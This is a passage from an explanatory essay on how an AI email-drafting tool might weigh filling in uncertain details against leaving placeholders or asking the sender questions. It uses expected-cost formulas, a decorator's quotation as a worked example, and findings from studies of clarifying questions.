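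A firm that relies on approvals can test them by occasionally adding an email with a wrong price or date to the approval list, blocking it from being sent, and recording whether the approver notices the error. If approvers let most of these emails through, the approvals provide little protection, and the firm would do better to limit what the agent can send without a person's input, perhaps to acknowledgements and confirmations of dates the customer has already chosen.

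## Weighing the cost of a wrong value against the cost of a question

When a tool doesn't know the decorator's price, asking her takes some of her time, but guessing may cost her several hundred pounds. To choose between them, we need some idea of how much time a question takes.

### What questions cost the people who answer them

Good questions can save time. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people each wrote a short document, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with one of three assistants: a model trained to collaborate, the same model without that training, or the untrained model prompted to be proactive. People with the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one, which implies that the prompt alone made the work about 6% longer. One person complained that the prompted version "asked me the same questions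 over and over". ResQ, the tool that Miura and colleagues tested, also sped up email replies by asking questions.

People don't answer questions indefinitely, though. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 76 people described pictures for an image generator over 456 rounds. They could answer up to 15 questions in each round and stop whenever they liked, and the median number answered was three. With a model trained to ask better questions, people answered 2.8 on average instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was about 21 words longer. The decorator's email needs three answers, so a tool that asked about tone and audience first might never get to the deposit.

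Needless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, had two annotators compare pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. The questions were scored on how much they were worth asking, and a question scored badly if the user had already given the answer or the tool could have looked it up. This score predicted which conversation the annotators would find more tiring in 74% of their answers. The number of words in the questions predicted it in 57%, not much better than chance.

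People are usually more satisfied when an assistant asks relevant questions. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others, and only 17% found the questions an effort.

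*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result. The 130 people who compared two health assistants found the one that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency. In an earlier round, only one person in ten directly answered questions inside long responses, partly because people didn't always notice them. A question below an email that looks finished could easily go unread too.

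Waiting also has a small downside. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 324,029 conversations on a site for comparing chatbots. Visitors who waited longer for the first answer were slightly less likely to ask a second question, but about as likely to return within a week.

This evidence is limited for business correspondence. Apart from the few people who used ResQ with their own Gmail accounts, nobody in these studies was writing to a client. Most participants had signed up to spend time with an assistant, whereas the decorator may be typing in a customer's hallway between jobs. None of the studies measured how often senders abandon an email because the tool asked a question.

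### The expected cost of each response

Rough numbers can show which differences matter, even without a measured cost. Let *q* be the chance that a filled value is right and *c* the chance that the sender catches a wrong one. (*c* stood for checking time in the earlier comparison of drafting times.) Let *L* be the loss if a wrong value reaches the recipient, and *k* the cost of correcting it before it does.

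A filled value is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The sender then either misses it and loses *L*, or catches it and spends *k*, so the expected cost is

filling = (1 − *q*)[(1 − *c*)*L* + *ck*]

A placeholder takes time worth *t* to fill. If *u* is the chance that it goes out blank and *M* the resulting loss,

placeholder = *t* + *uM*

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the decorator values her time at £1 a minute and needs a minute to correct a price, so *k* is £1. Give the tool's unsupported price a 30% chance of being right, which is generous. Suppose a wrong price would cost her £600, and that she catches 60% of wrong prices, nearly twice the rate at which the physicians caught faulty drafts. Filling in the price then costs

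0.7 × (0.4 × £600 + 0.6 × £1) = £168.42

For Dana's name, which the tool takes from the email thread, *q* might be 0.99 and *L* only £5. With the same *c* and *k*, filling costs

0.01 × (0.4 × £5 + 0.6 × £1) ≈ £0.03

A placeholder that takes 15 seconds to fill, and has a 2% chance of going out blank and causing a £20 loss, costs

£0.25 + 0.02 × £20 = £0.65

So the tool should fill in the name and leave the price blank, unless a question is cheaper still.

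The cost of a question depends on where the decorator is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the costs of notifying the person, answering and waiting. If she is still at the keyboard, answering takes perhaps 15 seconds, or 25p, and the delay is negligible. If she is up a ladder when the question arrives, she may lose ten minutes, or £10. If the email then waits until the afternoon, and the delay carries a 2% chance of losing a job that would earn her £1,000, that adds an expected £20.

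A £30 question is still much cheaper than a £168 guess, but the tool can also leave a placeholder. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the value of a question as the best expected outcome with the answer minus the best expected outcome without it. Without an answer, the tool's best option is the placeholder, so a question asked while she is at the keyboard saves her about 40p, not £168. When she is up the ladder, the placeholder is better, because the email waits either way and she can fill in the price when she comes down.

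*Value of Information* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for AI assistants. The assistant estimates the expected gain from each possible question, subtracts the question's cost and asks the one with the highest net gain. It stops asking when no question is worth its cost. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

The tool should usually search her records before asking, but not for long. In Wang and colleagues' model, *p* is the chance that the answer is in the records and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if so. After *n* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

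*pα*(1 − *α*)ⁿ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ⁿ]

If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.8, the first search has a 48% chance of finding the price. If it fails, the second has only an 18% chance, because the most likely explanation is now that she never wrote the price down.

### How sure the tool has to be

Filling is better than another response with cost *P* when (1 − *q*)[(1 − *c*)*L* + *ck*] is less than *P*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

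*q* > 1 − *P* / [(1 − *c*)*L* + *ck*]

Filling in Dana's name is better than using the 65p placeholder if the name is at least 75% likely to be correct. For the price, the threshold is 99.7%. The next table shows how the price threshold changes with the decorator's chance of catching an error.

| Chance of catching a wrong price | Expected cost of filling at *q* = 0.3 | How sure the tool must be |
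|---|---|---|
| 0 | £420.00 | 99.9% |
| One third | £280.23 | 99.8% |
| 0.6 | £168.42 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | £42.63 | 98.9% |
| 1 | £0.70 | 35% |

The first row describes an agent that sends emails without review. In the last row, she catches every wrong price, but filling still costs slightly more than the placeholder because correcting a price takes her longer than typing one into a blank. If both took 15 seconds, she would have to catch about 99.9% of wrong prices for filling to be cheaper. No study of people checking AI drafts has found a catch rate close to that.

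By the same condition, filling in the name at 99% certainty is cheaper than asking unless a mistake would cost more than £161. A wrong greeting wouldn't cost that much, but sending the offer to the other Dana Reyes might.

Software can ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones, as a test in *CLARA* (2026) illustrates. The CLARA system answers questions about cancer genetics data and asks for clarification when different readings would change the result. It missed no query that needed clarification but interrupted 13 that didn't. A machine-learning alternative interrupted far less often but missed one. CLARA therefore avoided one miss by adding at most 13 interruptions, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 13 times as much harm as an interruption. This ratio comes from one small test, and the paper warns that frequent interruptions could lead users to disregard them.

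### Where the comparison breaks down

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but asking a question can change it. Zheng and colleagues planted a mistake in two of the three answers each person received. People who had answered questions beforehand spent 55 seconds reviewing an answer, while the others spent 81, and they accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. If the tool asks about the start day and deposit but fills in the price, and she then catches only 50% of wrong prices instead of 60%, the expected cost of the filled price rises from £168.42 to £210.35.

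People were also more likely to leave mistakes in the parts of an answer that the questions had covered, keeping 72% of the faulty passages there unchanged, compared with 59% elsewhere. One assistant followed the user's wish to install a lock without help but chose a lock that would arrive after the deadline. Similarly, if the decorator answers "Wednesday" and the tool writes "Wednesday 15 December", she may see the day she chose and not notice that the 15th is a Tuesday. The study can't show whether people left more of these mistakes because they had answered a question or because the passage matched their preference. Either way, software should check the details she was asked about as carefully as the rest.

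Another problem is deciding whose loss counts. Suppose a tool is 95% sure of a meeting date, and a mistake would cost the sender £5 of embarrassment. Filling in the date costs about 13p, well below the cost of a placeholder. If the recipient might also waste £120 on a train ticket, *L* is £125 and the cost rises to £2.53, which makes the placeholder the better choice. A tool that counts only the sender's losses will therefore fill in too many dates. With prices, whatever the decorator loses by charging too little, Dana saves, but the decorator's own tool should still count the decorator's loss.

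The most serious difficulty is that the tool may misjudge *q*. Wang and colleagues assume that the system knows or has estimated its chances, and they leave unknown chances to future research. A model that is wrongly 99.8% sure of £4,850 will put the cost of filling at 48p and write the price, but if the true *q* is 0.3, the cost is £168.42. The provenance check suggests the cruder but safer rule of never filling in an unsupported value that could cause a large loss, however confident the model is.

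A question may also fail to produce the value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) allows for this by having its simulated users dismiss any question that their background information doesn't answer. If the decorator ignores one question in five and the tool falls back on a placeholder, that adds 0.2 × £0.65, or 13p, to the cost of asking, which doesn't change the decision at the keyboard.

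The deposit doesn't fit the formula, because *q* has no meaning until the decorator has chosen a percentage. *Value of Information* assumes that the user already has an intention for the question to reveal. The people describing pictures had a fixed image in front of them, and that paper acknowledges that preferences in real requests may still be changing.

### Three responses in one email

These costs differ so much between details that no single response suits the whole email. Suppose the decorator is still at her keyboard and the tool has found her October quotation.

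| Detail | What the tool has | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's name | The instruction | Fill it in |
| Week of 14 December | "The week after next" and the calendar | Fill it in |
| Price | £4,600 in a quotation nearly two months old | Ask, and show the old figure |
| Start day | Nothing, but she probably knows it | Ask |
| Deposit percentage | Nothing, and she may not have decided | Leave a placeholder |
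| Deposit in pounds | Nothing to calculate from yet | Calculate it later |

The old quotation isn't good enough to use without asking. Even if it had a 90% chance of still being right, filling in £4,600 would have an expected cost of 0.1 × £240.60, or about £24, compared with 25p for asking.

The tool leaves brackets in the draft for the missing details and displays two questions beside it: "What is the price now? Your quotation of 12 October was £4,600. Which day will you start?" The decorator remembers Dana's call about the harder-wearing paint and types "£5,200, Wednesday". The tool fills in both answers and works out that Wednesday is 16 December.

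The draft still reads "please pay a deposit of [deposit, % of price]". The decorator wants to look up what the paint will cost her before deciding, so she leaves the bracket there, and the send check stops the email from going out early. That evening she settles on 20%. The software calculates the amount, and she reads the email once more and sends it:

> Dear Dana,
>
> I would be glad to repaint your second-floor offices. The price for the work is £5,200, and I can start on Wednesday 16 December. To confirm the booking, please pay a 20% deposit (£1,040) in advance.
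>
> Kind regards

The wording is the same as in the assistant's first attempt, but the price is £350 higher, the work starts two days later and the deposit is £172.50 lower.
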